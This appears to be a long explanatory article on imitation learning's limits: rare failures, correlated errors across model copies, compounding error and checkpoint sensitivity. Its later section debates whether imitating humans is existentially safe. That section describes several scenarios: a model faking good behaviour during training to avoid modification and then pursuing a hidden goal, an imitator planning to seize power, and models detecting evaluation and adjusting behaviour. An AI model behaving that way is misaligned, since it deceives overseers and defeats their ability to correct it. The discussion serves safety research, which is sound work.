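Cohen and colleagues argue that hedging should also be greatest in unfamiliar situations, because an imitator doesn't know enough there to rule out actions the human would never take. They prove that an idealised learner keeps encountering simple new kinds of event, however long its record grows. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

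Traffic simulators provide some evidence of the problem. Yan and colleagues report that earlier simulators based on imitation, such as SimNet, had crash rates significantly higher than those in real traffic. These rates don't show how many of the extra crashes came from unfamiliar situations and how many from slight errors in ordinary ones.

A failure that is rare in the data can also become common in use. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, note that people can make a failure far more frequent by searching for inputs that cause it. The model may therefore face conditions unlike the ordinary ones in which the human demonstrator rarely failed.

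### How long a clean record has to be

Since the loss is such a poor guide to rare failures, developers have to look for them by running the model. If it fails with probability $p$ in each trial, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After $n$ trials without a failure, we can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. This is the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, medical writers were discussing it by 1975, and regulators now require drug companies to use it for side effects that never appeared in their trials.

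To show that a car crashes less than once per million miles, developers need about three million miles without a crash. In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock made the same calculation for deaths. At the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a self-driving car would need 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

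These are minimum distances. They assume a perfect record, and driving them would show only that the car is probably no worse than people. Kalra and Paddock calculate that the same fleet would need about 400 years to drive the 8.8 billion miles required to estimate a death rate of about this size to within 20%. The human rate is much easier to measure because Americans drive nearly three trillion miles a year.

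Even if none of the crashes in Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles had been fatal, that record would fall just short of the 275 million miles needed. The rule also assumes a constant failure rate, but Waymo changed its software many times during those miles. Strictly speaking, a clean record is evidence only about the software version that produced it.

A clean record on one kind of road is also weak evidence about another. The drug-safety guide applies the rule separately to groups of patients, such as older people, and it should be applied separately to driving conditions too. If construction zones make up one mile in 1,000, then three million clean miles include only 3,000 in construction zones. Those 3,000 miles can rule out a failure rate there above one per 1,000 miles, but not a lower one. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, adds that a count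 of zero is only as reliable as the methods used to detect harm. If a robot evaluation overlooks damaged objects, a robot that damages them will still have a clean record.

Language models are easier to test because researchers can run them many times and read their probabilities. But confirming a failure rate below one in a billion by ordinary sampling would take three billion answers without a failure. Parulekar and Liu instead break one very unlikely event into a series of more likely ones. If one sample in ten reaches a certain level of danger, one in ten of those reaches a higher level, and so on for nine levels, the overall probability is one in a billion. Each step needs only enough samples to measure a probability of about 10%.

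They tested this on very small transformers, with one, two or four layers, for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Their method was generally more accurate than the best earlier one, though the two were about equal in the two-layer model. The earlier method tended to overestimate the danger, which made it the better choice when missing a failure was much worse than a false alarm.

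Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, apply a similar idea to modern large models. Their program generates many answers at once and uses the model's internal activity to keep shifting computation towards the unfinished answers that seem more likely to end in the failure. This was more efficient and reliable than ordinary sampling. Jones and colleagues' method extrapolates beyond the range of the test, but they acknowledge that a test may be too small to show how the extreme tail behaves. All of these methods require someone to specify the failure in advance.

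### Failures that copies share

A failure rate per trial also doesn't show whether failures happen together. People mostly lapse at different times, whereas copies of one model tend to fail on the same input. Suppose 1,000 agents face the same case, and each fails in one case out of 1,000. The table compares agents that fail independently with copies that always respond identically.

| | Independent agents | Identical copies |
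|---|---|---|
| Average failures per case | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that none fail | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail | Practically zero | 0.1% |
| CVaR (average failures in the worst 1% of cases) | About 4 | 100 |

The averages are the same, but the copies' worst outcomes are far worse. In practice, the copies would rarely all meet the same case at once, though a power cut that put out a city's traffic lights might come close. When similar cases are spread over months, the copies fail on each one until somebody fixes the fault, as Waymo's cars did in closed construction zones. A fix can then reach every copy at once, unlike with human drivers.

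Real groups of people and real models both fall between these extremes. People share some failures, such as crashes in fog or the traps that catch most chess players. Copies of a model can respond differently if they choose their actions at random, but that doesn't make them independent. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that errors in separate answers from the same language model had a correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy.

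Different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

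*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports even closer agreement, with failing models choosing the same wrong answer 87% of the time. As a result, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Some wrong answers also tempt people, and neither study measured how often people who are wrong choose the same wrong answer.

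Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, does make a comparison with people. Nine models from seven families answered three sets of 1,000 questions about short texts, such as whether one sentence contradicts another. Kohli then calculated how many independent voters the panel was worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

where $k$ is the number of models and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between their errors. On one set, the correlation was 0.391, so nine models were worth 2.18 independent ones. Adding more models like them could never raise the figure above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such question. Over the three sets, the panel was worth 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes, compared with an estimated 4.0 to 5.8 for groups of ten people.

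The estimate for people is probably too favourable. The correct answer to each question was the majority view of 100 people, so a mistake that most of them shared counted as correct. Kohli also estimated the human figure by drawing answers from the pooled responses instead of following individuals.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models on 568 questions. The study compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on different questions.

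Correlations between pairs also don't determine how often a whole group fails together. Suppose three agents each fail half the time and no two have correlated errors. It could be that either none or exactly two fail each time, so the three never all fail together. It could also be that either exactly one or all three fail each time, and then they all fail together a quarter of the time. Chen proves that this ambiguity exists for any group of three or more.

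All 67 models that Chen tested failed on the same 5.2% of one set of mathematics problems, more than twice the 2.3% that a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. That 5.2% is only 17 problems, and mistakes in the answer key could explain some of them, since a wrong key would make every model appear wrong. Shared failures also depended on the question format. Of 79 science questions, none was missed by every model when the models had options to choose from, but ten were when they had to write their own answers.

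Shared errors are especially important when one model checks another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that both are wrong as

$$P(\text{both wrong})=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are their error rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. They measured how often pairs of models accepted the same false statement, using classifiers that read each model's internal activity. Choosing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of classifier, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, the correlation also fell, yet the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

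For errors this common, the models' individual error rates matter about as much as the correlation, but the correlation matters far more for rare failures. If two systems each fail once in a million cases and their failures are independent, both fail once in a trillion cases. With a correlation of 0.3, both fail about once in 3.3 million cases, so the second system works in only about 70% of the cases where the first fails. However, the correlations were measured on much more common errors and could be higher or lower for failures this rare.

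## How small deviations grow over a long run

Compounding error, in which one deviation leads to others, is one of the oldest worries about imitation. It may also be the simplest explanation of how an imitator could match its demonstrator almost all the time and still do much worse in its worst cases.

### The Ross and Bagnell bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the extra cost of behavioural cloning can grow with the square of the length of the run. Suppose that a run has $T$ steps, that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that the clone chooses differently from the demonstrator in a share $\epsilon$ of the situations the demonstrator meets. In the form given by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, the bound is

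$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the clone's average total cost per run and $J(\pi^*)$ is the demonstrator's. The chance of at least one deviation in $T$ steps is at most $T\epsilon$. After a deviation, the clone may be somewhere the demonstrator never went, and every remaining step could go wrong. There are at most $T$ of those, which gives $T\epsilon\times T$.

Take $\epsilon=0.0001$ and $T=1{,}000$, and compare a clone that recovers from each deviation at once with one that never recovers.

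| | Recovers at once | Never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one bad step | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Average bad steps per run | 0.1 | 48 |
| Average bad steps in the affected runs | 1.05 | 509 |
| CVaR (average bad steps in the worst 10% of runs) | 1 | 484 |

Both clones agree with the demonstrator in 99.99% of the demonstrator's situations, so their training scores would look the same. But the clone that never recovers has about 480 times as many bad steps, and they all occur in fewer than a tenth of its runs. If the runs were twice as long, the average number of bad steps per run would double to 0.2 for the clone that recovers and nearly quadruple to 187 for the one that doesn't.

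Compounding can also make the worst runs worse when the averages are equal. A careless person who makes a bad move at random on 4.8% of steps, but always recovers immediately, would also average 48 bad steps per run. Their worst 10% of runs would average about 60 bad steps, compared with 484 for the clone.

The bound in this example is 100, about twice the figure for never recovering. A clone could reach 100 if all its deviations came at the start. If it had a 10% chance of going wrong on the first step and no chance later, its average error rate per step would still be 0.0001, but each failure would ruin the whole run.

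Most real tasks lie between these extremes. A car can recover from drifting ten centimetres but not from going off a bridge. Ross and colleagues measure this with a number $u$, the most that a single wrong action can add to the total loss if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If $\epsilon$ is the imitator's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, its total loss over $T$ steps exceeds the demonstrator's by at most $uT\epsilon$. When $u$ is small, the extra loss grows only in proportion to the length of the run.

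A clone that has learned to repeat its previous action can also repeat its own mistakes, because its inputs reflect what it just did. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) gives the example of a clone driving towards a yellow light. If the clone wrongly accelerates once, it becomes more likely to accelerate again.

### Asking the demonstrator for help

The bound $uT\epsilon$ requires a low error rate in the situations the imitator itself reaches, and ordinary demonstrations don't cover those. Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation") to collect the missing examples. First, an ordinary clone acts, and the demonstrator says what they would have done in each situation it reaches. DAgger adds these answers to the data, trains a new model on everything collected so far, and repeats the process with the new model.

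"A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning" tested DAgger on a racing game in which a person demonstrated how to steer a kart around a track that floats in space. Each round of training added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. A model trained only on the person's driving kept falling off the track. More laps of good driving didn't help, because the laps were nearly all alike and showed no recoveries. An earlier method by Ross and Bagnell still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds, while DAgger had stopped falling after 15. The paper doesn't report how often the human driver fell, so the test doesn't measure how much worse the model drove than the person it imitated.

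In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that could calculate the consequences of every move. It always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. The model trained to copy it often ended up pressed against an obstacle and stayed there, because it had no examples of getting free. DAgger's models got stuck too, but DAgger then trained them on the moves the planner would have made there, and they learned to get free. They travelled an average of about 3,000 units through stages roughly 4,250 long.

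Errors compounded much less in a handwriting test, where a model read each word one letter at a time and used its previous guess to help with the next. Training on correct previous letters gave 83.6% accuracy, and DAgger raised this to 85.5%. The model also had an image of each letter, so the previous guess was only a small part of its input.

DAgger's main drawback is the work it requires from the demonstrator. A person has to judge the right steering angle for a car they aren't steering, without feeling the effect of their answer. Early versions of the model may also be too dangerous to use on a road.

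### When long runs need not make cloning worse

In 2024, Foster and colleagues revised the classic account by showing that cloning with the usual logarithmic loss can, under certain conditions, do equally well on short and long runs.

The proof considers whole runs instead of separate steps. Suppose a candidate model would disagree with a perfectly consistent demonstrator at some point in 10% of runs. The chance that none of 100 demonstrated runs would expose the difference is $0.9^{100}$, or about one in 38,000. This is true whether a run has ten steps or 10,000, because the extra steps in which the model could go wrong are also extra steps in which a demonstration could expose the error.

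For a consistent demonstrator, the clone's average shortfall is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrated runs, $R$ is the range of the total reward for a run, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training could choose from. The length of the run does not appear directly, but it can enter through $R$ or $|\Pi|$. If every step can earn a point, $R$ grows with the length. If the model has separate parameters for each step, $|\Pi|$ grows too. The table shows how the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy then depends on the length of the run.

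| | Same parameters at every step | Separate parameters for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward has a fixed range | No dependence | Proportional to length |
| Every step can earn up to one point | Proportional to length | Proportional to length squared |

Most modern imitators, including language models, use the same parameters at every step, which is the favourable case. But the result also requires one of the candidate models to match the demonstrator exactly. The kart test probably didn't meet this condition, because its model computed the steering angle as a weighted sum of pixel colours, and people don't steer that way. This may be why DAgger helped so much there, even though Foster and colleagues prove that consulting the demonstrator gives no general advantage when their conditions hold.

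People are also inconsistent, which weakens the guarantee. Four times as much data may halve the shortfall instead of cutting it to a quarter. If every step can earn a point, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the run's length, even with shared parameters. The growth is slower when the demonstrator's inconsistencies hardly affect the outcome.

In Foster and colleagues' experiments, the demonstrators were programs trained by reinforcement learning. On a simulated walker and the Atari game BeamRider, the clone's shortfall, as a share of the possible reward, did not grow as runs got longer. Results for text generation were similar but less clear.

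For consistent demonstrators, the proof limits how often a run contains any disagreement, which helps in judging the worst runs, but it doesn't limit how bad the runs with disagreements are. If a clone disagrees with its demonstrator in 1% of runs, those runs could still be the worst 1%.

### Continuous actions

A language model can produce exactly the same word as a person, but a car trained to imitate a driver will almost never match the driver's steering angle exactly. Even a difference of less than a thousandth of a degree counts as a disagreement. An argument based on how often the two disagree is therefore of little use for steering, where the important question is whether tiny differences fade or grow.

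Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that small deviations can grow exponentially even in tasks that look easy. In these tasks, the effect of any disturbance gradually fades, both when the system is left alone and when the demonstrator controls it. The demonstrator is perfectly consistent and responds smoothly, so similar situations lead to similar actions. Yet in some of these tasks, the imitator's error over a run of $T$ steps is at least a constant times $1.05^T$ times the error achievable on the demonstrator's own data, up to a ceiling. The factor $1.05^T$ is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200.

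The proof uses two systems, A and B, whose demonstrations look identical. Both demonstrators hold one quantity, called drift here, at exactly zero, so the recordings never show how they would correct it. In one version of the construction, if an imitator copies everything the recordings do show, each step multiplies any drift by $1.5+a$ in system A and by $-0.875+a$ in system B, where $a$ is the strength of the imitator's reaction to drift.

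Drift shrinks only if this multiplier is between −1 and 1. That requires $a$ to be between −2.5 and −0.5 in system A, and between −0.125 and 1.875 in system B. No value works for both, and the imitator cannot distinguish the two systems. The best compromise is about −0.31, which makes drift grow by 19% a step in either system. A drift of 0.001 would then exceed 1 after 41 steps.

Doing nothing would keep both systems stable, but it would not imitate the demonstrator. In system A, a link between drift and a second quantity normally limits the drift. The behaviour copied from the demonstrator cancels that link.

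The theorem covers any training method that learns only from the recordings, even one that knows the true cost of each action. It does not cover methods that let the imitator practise or consult the demonstrator, and it assumes that the learner doesn't know how the system responds to its actions. It also applies only to "simple" imitators, which have three properties:

- They respond smoothly, so that near zero drift their reaction is close to a single value of $a$.
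- They have no memory. An imitator with a memory could try one correction and reverse it if the drift grew.
- Any randomness in their actions is the same in every situation.

An imitator that lacks any one of these properties can avoid this problem. Diffusion policies can vary their randomness with the situation. Action chunking, in which a robot carries out several planned actions before looking again, gives a policy a kind of memory. In a simulation of the difficult system, a diffusion policy did better than plain cloning, and chunks of four or eight actions improved it further. The plain clone's rollouts got worse during training even as its loss on held-out data fell. Over long runs, however, random commands worked better than any of the trained policies.

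Simchowitz and colleagues also analysed a broader class of smooth imitators whose randomness can depend on the situation. They found that small deviations could still compound, but only in very rare runs. Developers will find such a failure harder to detect than one that happens in half of all tests.

The problem is worse when the system is unstable without the demonstrator's control, like a pole balanced on a cart. For some such tasks with enough dimensions, error grows exponentially for every imitator that learns only from ordinary demonstrations. These are worst-case results, and Foster and colleagues' simulated walker shows that exponential growth is not inevitable with continuous actions. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain cloning avoids it when the demonstrator's corrections stabilise the system and the demonstrations vary enough to include small departures in every direction.

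### Why chunks and noise help

In a stable system, an imitator's corrections may be what makes its mistakes grow. Action chunking, in which a robot carries out several actions before observing again, can then help, even though the robot cannot correct mistakes within a chunk. Suppose each reaction to a deviation doubles it, while each step without a reaction shrinks it by 20%. If the imitator reacts at every step, the deviation doubles every step. If it reacts once every eight steps, each chunk multiplies the deviation by $2\times0.8^7$, or about 0.42, so it shrinks toward zero. With chunks of four, the factor is about 1.02 and the deviation still grows, so chunking helps only if the chunks are long enough.

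Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this. With long enough chunks in a stable system, the squared error over a whole run is at most a constant times the squared error on the demonstrations, however long the run. The chunks usually don't need to be very long. The proof assumes the imitator's plans would be stable in some imagined version of the system, which need not be accurate.

To benefit from chunking, the robot has to carry out the chunk of actions, not just predict it. In a simulated task of hanging up a tool, carrying out slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply, while training the model to predict further ahead made little lasting difference. The demonstrator was a trained policy whose actions depended only on the current state, so chunking cannot have helped by reproducing a person's pauses or memory.

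Chunking suits robot arms because the model usually specifies a position and a separate controller moves the arm there, correcting small disturbances. Chunking performed very badly on a simulated two-legged runner without such a controller. In unstable systems like this one, the demonstrations have to change.

Zhang and colleagues randomly disturb the demonstrator's actions but record the intended ones. If an operator commands "straight ahead" and the noise turns the arm slightly left, the log still contains "straight ahead", followed by the operator's correction. Recording the disturbed action instead would teach the model to copy the noise, which was catastrophic in their tests. They also keep some undisturbed demonstrations, because a model trained only on disturbed runs may learn a slightly different path.

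The noise doesn't need to cover every possible situation. Both the noise and the imitator's errors affect the world through actions, so both push the system furthest in the directions where it is most sensitive. The demonstrations therefore contain the most corrections where the imitator will need them most. Zhang and colleagues prove that squared error then grows at most in proportion to the length of the run, under assumptions that include smooth dynamics and a demonstrator who can recover.

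In simulated running tasks, disturbing the demonstrator's controls worked about as well as DAgger, and the demonstrator never had to watch the imitator. Arentz's flight simulator used much the same idea in 1994, with random turbulence. The demonstrators in Zhang and colleagues' experiments were trained programs, which don't tire or lose concentration, as people might, when their controls are repeatedly disturbed.

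### Neighbouring versions of the same model

Compounding also makes an imitator's behaviour sensitive to when training stops. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) trained one network to imitate another that controlled a simulated walker. They made the task as easy as they could, with 1,000 demonstrated runs of 1,000 steps each, a consistent demonstrator, and an imitator network at least as capable as the demonstrator's. The loss on held-back data fell smoothly, but the reward in rollouts varied widely between checkpoints (saved versions of the model), even those one training update apart.

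Each update uses a small random batch of examples, so it moves the model's parameters slightly too far in one direction or another. The effect on any one action is negligible, but over 1,000 steps it can determine whether the walker keeps its balance. Block and colleagues illustrate this with a cliff, where the loss changes gradually as the parameters move but the reward collapses once they pass a certain point.

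The experiments covered 278 variations of the training procedure. Larger networks, a different type of network and standard ways of preventing memorisation did not stop the swings. Neither did an unlimited supply of fresh demonstrations, so lack of data was not the cause. Larger batches and smaller updates helped but made training slower or more expensive.

The best remedy was to average the parameters over recent updates:

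$$\tilde\theta_{t+1}=(1-\gamma)\,\tilde\theta_t+\gamma\,\theta_{t+1}$$

Here $\theta_{t+1}$ is the newest set of parameters, $\tilde\theta_t$ is the running average, and $\gamma$ is the weight of the newest set. With $\gamma=0.01$, the average mostly reflects the last few hundred updates, and their random errors largely cancel. Averaging reduced the swings in every setup tested and never made performance worse. Without averaging, the swings were milder on some tasks, including one with a simulated humanoid.

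Results from one checkpoint may therefore be a poor guide to how the next will perform. If a developer measures a clone's failure rate, trains the clone a little longer and then releases it, the released model could fail much more often even though its loss has hardly changed. Comparisons with people that test only one checkpoint have the same weakness, because a different checkpoint might have reversed the result.

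Block and colleagues found similar sensitivity in a small language model trained on children's stories. They gave neighbouring checkpoints the same opening, about a boy and a dog who find a ball near a pit, and always chose the most likely next word. In one checkpoint's continuation, the boy agreed to share the ball and a girl joined the game. After one more update, the model instead wrote that the ball fell into the pit and a frog brought it back. Both stories are fine, so in this case a tiny change in the model changed its output without making it fail.

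## The argument that imitating humans is inherently safe

Besides accidents such as clipping a parked car, inventing a birthday or falling off a floating race track, people worry that an advanced AI might deliberately take control from humans, and might even cause human extinction. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that a system trained only to imitate humans would be very unlikely to do this.

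Cohen and Hutter argue that an imitator that took control of humanity and then let everyone die would be an extremely poor imitation of any person, and easy to tell apart from one. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would accept its extinction. Because an advanced imitator will probably imitate people well, Cohen and Hutter expect anyone who predicts such a takeover to explain, step by step, how training towards human behaviour could lead to behaviour so unlike it. They are much more worried about reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, because developers train those to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like. They want regulators to restrict such agents and treat imitators more lightly.

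### Six ways it might fail

Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments against their view. Two come from Eliezer Yudkowsky and one each from Paul Christiano, David Krueger, Gwern Branwen, and Evan Hubinger and colleagues. In most of these arguments, part of the imitator comes to pursue its own goal.

| Argument | How the imitator might become dangerous | Cohen and Hutter's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Attention director | Predicting people well means choosing what to think about. The part that chooses aims at accurate predictions, and seizing power would bring more resources for making them. | That part has only ever affected the computation around it, so it has no reason to consider effects on the outside world. |
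| Cartesian demon | The model considers the possibility that distant intelligent beings are broadcasting its data, and copies the "mistakes" they insert to gain influence here. | The same explanation without the beings is simpler. |
| Simplicity of optimality | "Do this as well as possible" is a simpler rule than "do this as a human would", so the model learns the simpler one. | The simpler rule doesn't fit the data, because people visibly don't plan optimally. |
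| Character destiny | The model treats its own output as a story about a superintelligent AI and continues the plot. | The human author it imitates doesn't know how to take over the world, so the story contains no plan that would work. |
| Rational subroutine | A model that can predict human planning must be able to plan, and could plan to seize power. | Working out a plan in order to predict somebody does not carry it out. |
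| Deceptive alignment | Part of the model imitates people during training to protect itself from changes, then pursues its own goal after release. | Training wouldn't teach that part the beliefs it needs, and would tend to wear it away. |

Some critics hold these views tentatively. Christiano considers the demon argument only possibly correct, and Branwen thinks the story scenario is just plausible enough to discuss.

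The reply to the character-destiny argument works for plans that need superhuman skill, but less well for simple harm. An author can write a scene in which an AI deletes a company's files. If a model writes such a scene and its output goes to a real terminal, the command will work. Text about AI also affects how models behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of it. Extra synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models behave notably worse, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. When users address a model as an AI, the closest match in its training data may be what people have written about AI rather than how people themselves behave.

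### Copying a planner

Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, starts from the idea that people make decisions through a process that involves planning. A flexible model trained to reproduce those decisions should learn a similar but not identical process. For example, if people plan only a certain distance ahead, the model might learn to plan without that limit. Such a planner could find power useful for almost any goal.

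Cohen and Krueger debated whether imitating humans is inherently safe in *Just Imitate Humans?* (2019), an online discussion that Cohen started. Krueger expected most reasonable learning methods to treat unlimited planning as the simpler explanation of the data. Cohen replied that a good predictor would immediately rule this out, because the people in the data don't take over the world. The predictor might still model people as planning in a human-like way towards a slightly wrong goal, but Cohen didn't think that would be catastrophic.

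Krueger called this a very good argument, but was thinking of a neural network rather than an ideal predictor. Networks often seem to learn a general rule first and its exceptions later. A model might go through a dangerous period when it has learned to plan but not yet to plan like a human.

How strongly the data count against a wrong hypothesis about the human depends heavily on the type of learner. Suppose that in ten out of a million recorded decisions, an unlimited planner would probably have acted differently from the human. The hypothesis of unlimited planning gives each of the human's ten choices a probability of 0.01, while the correct hypothesis gives each 0.9. An ideal predictor multiplies these ratios together, so the ten decisions count against unlimited planning by a factor of $90^{10}$, or about 35 billion billion. In the average loss used for behavioural cloning, the same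 ten decisions separate the two hypotheses by only 0.000045. A network trained on that loss might therefore learn the human's planning limits last, or only for situations like those ten.

A clone doesn't act during training, so the dangerous period matters only if developers stop training too early or if the missing limits concern situations outside the training data. In chess, networks that imitated strong players without searching ahead have so far erred in the other direction, planning worse than the players. Krueger was also unsure how serious the problem was, because an approximate copy may be good enough and developers could choose types of model that are unlikely to plan.

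### Behaving well only during training

In the deceptive alignment scenario, part of the model has its own goal and detects that it is in training. It predicts that training will change its parameters if it imitates badly, so it imitates well until it is released. Cohen and Hutter point out that the original examples by Hubinger and colleagues involved reinforcement learning, and they give two reasons why the scenario should not apply to imitators.

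One argument is that a goal-directed part of the network would have no need to believe in a lasting world into which developers will later release it. In training, the network receives a situation, makes a prediction and is then updated. The goal-directed part survives only if it improves these predictions, and it never observes its output affecting anything outside the network.

The other reason is that training would gradually remove the goal-directed part. Some other part of the network has to do the actual imitation, and the goal-directed part only has to approve the result every time. "A rock could do that," Cohen and Hutter write. Training would tend to replace it with something that always approves, or find a better use for its parameters. They admit that this argument is not conclusive, partly because it depends on the design of the network. The argument becomes more complicated if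 the same parameters are used for both imitation and pursuing goals.

Some evidence counts against both replies. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, from the research organisation LawZero, cites work in which AI systems detected that they were being evaluated, or possibly even trained, and adjusted their behaviour. A model could learn how developers train and release models from web text, without observing the process. Training also doesn't reliably remove behaviour that it never triggers. The retrained GPT-4o, for example, relapsed when its instructions resembled its old coding data. But that model had already been through reinforcement learning, and researchers had caused its misalignment with further training. Neither finding shows that imitation by itself produces a hidden goal.

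### When the imitator cannot match its target

In *Against mimicry*, Christiano objects that a machine often cannot do exactly what a person does, because machines and people have different abilities. A system that copied its user perfectly would never do anything the user wouldn't do, so it would try to take over the world only if the user would. The objection doesn't require the machine to have a hidden goal.

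Suppose a person stacks some blocks in three seconds, but the pile collapses in 5% of attempts. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but its failures look just like the person's. By several natural measures, the robot's best imitation is to fail every time. It then has a 5% chance of doing the same thing as the person, compared with no chance if it stacks the blocks slowly. The KL divergence weighted by the robot's actions is $\ln(1/0.05)$, or about 3, if the robot always fails. It is infinite if the robot ever stacks the blocks slowly, because the person never does that.

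The usual cloning loss leads to the same result. If $m$ is the robot's probability of each outcome, the average loss is

$$-0.95\ln m(\text{fast success})-0.05\ln m(\text{failure})$$

Slow success doesn't appear in this formula because the person never succeeds slowly. If the robot can manage a fast success only once in a million attempts, the loss is lowest when it fails on all the others. The robot then fails almost 100% of the time, compared with 5% for the person, even though it does only things the person sometimes does.

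Real training would rarely go this far, because many loss functions would treat a slow success as fairly close to a fast one. But a language model that invents a birthday has a similar problem, because it can reproduce the form of the writer's answer without the knowledge behind it.

Christiano concludes that imitation offers no guarantee that "the agent won't do anything I wouldn't do". We shouldn't want that guarantee either, because the best thing for this robot to do is stack the blocks slowly, which a person wouldn't do. Rewarding the robot for good results or high ratings instead would bring back the problems of reward that imitation was supposed to avoid.

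### Three claims about safety

When people call imitation safe, they may mean any of three things:

- An imitator will not seek a catastrophe.
- An imitator has no more accidents than its demonstrators.
- An imitator stays safe when it has more speed, copies or power than they had.

Cohen and Hutter's argument concerns whether an imitator would seek catastrophe. The evidence on rare failures has little bearing on that, because a robot that freezes in front of a cup is not pursuing a plan. The closest thing to a counterexample is that language models trained on insecure code talked about ruling the world, but this effect was inconsistent in base models.

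Later work by Cohen, Hutter and others shows a more serious limitation. After an unprecedented event, an ideal imitator must give some probability to the possibility that the human would, from then on, pursue some goal as effectively as possible. The simpler this possibility is to describe, the more probability it gets. If the description adds 100 bits to the imitator's account of the human, the probability can be as low as one in $2^{100}$, or about one in $10^{30}$, but no lower. More demonstrations of ordinary behaviour don't reduce it, since they fit this possibility just as well as the possibility that the human keeps behaving ordinarily.

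A pure imitator would practically never act on a probability that small. But reinforcement learning can find the behaviour and make it common, and the usual penalty for moving away from the imitator is too weak to prevent this. In an experiment with the language model Mixtral, reinforcement learning did exploit the base model's reluctance to rule out simple behaviour, with results that Cohen and colleagues call bad but not catastrophic. The safety argument therefore doesn't extend to products that have had reinforcement learning after imitation. (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda have designed a different imitator, which asks for help when it is uncertain.)

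The evidence on accidents is mixed. A chess model with the right information blundered about as often as people in the same positions, but the uncorrected roundabout simulator crashed far more often than real drivers. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that an imitator's small errors can grow exponentially over a run, even in a stable system.

Safe behaviour may also be harder to transfer to new tasks than ordinary skill. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate either a teacher that did tasks safely or one that ignored safety. In one experiment, a simulated quadcopter flew to a chosen location while avoiding high-risk areas or coping with disturbances. In another, a Llama 3.2 language model did customer-management tasks. The two teachers were about equally easy to copy on the training tasks, but the safe teacher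 was considerably harder to copy on new ones.

The explanation is that safe behaviour depends on the task in a more complicated way. A drone that ignores safety can fly straight to its destination, and moving the destination by a metre barely changes the route. If there is a restricted area in between, the same metre may change which side the drone should pass on. Slutzky and colleagues measure this sensitivity with the Lipschitz constant

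$$\mathrm{Lip}(K)=\sup_{Q_1\ne Q_2}\frac{\|K(Q_1)-K(Q_2)\|}{\|Q_1-Q_2\|}$$

where $Q$ describes a task and $K(Q)$ is the best controller for it. For a simple class of control systems, and under technical conditions, they prove that this constant can be arbitrarily larger when the controller has to withstand the worst possible disturbances. In the experiments, they measured how far the imitator's actions were from the teacher's, not how many accidents it had. The results make a worse accident rate on new tasks more likely but don't measure one.

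### More speed and more copies

An imitator with the human accident rate would still cause more accidents if it did more work. Suppose a person makes one serious mistake in ten years. A copy that works 100 times as fast makes one about every five weeks, and 1,000 such copies make one about every 53 minutes. The amount of useful work rises by the same factor, but people have far less time to notice a mistake and stop it from spreading.

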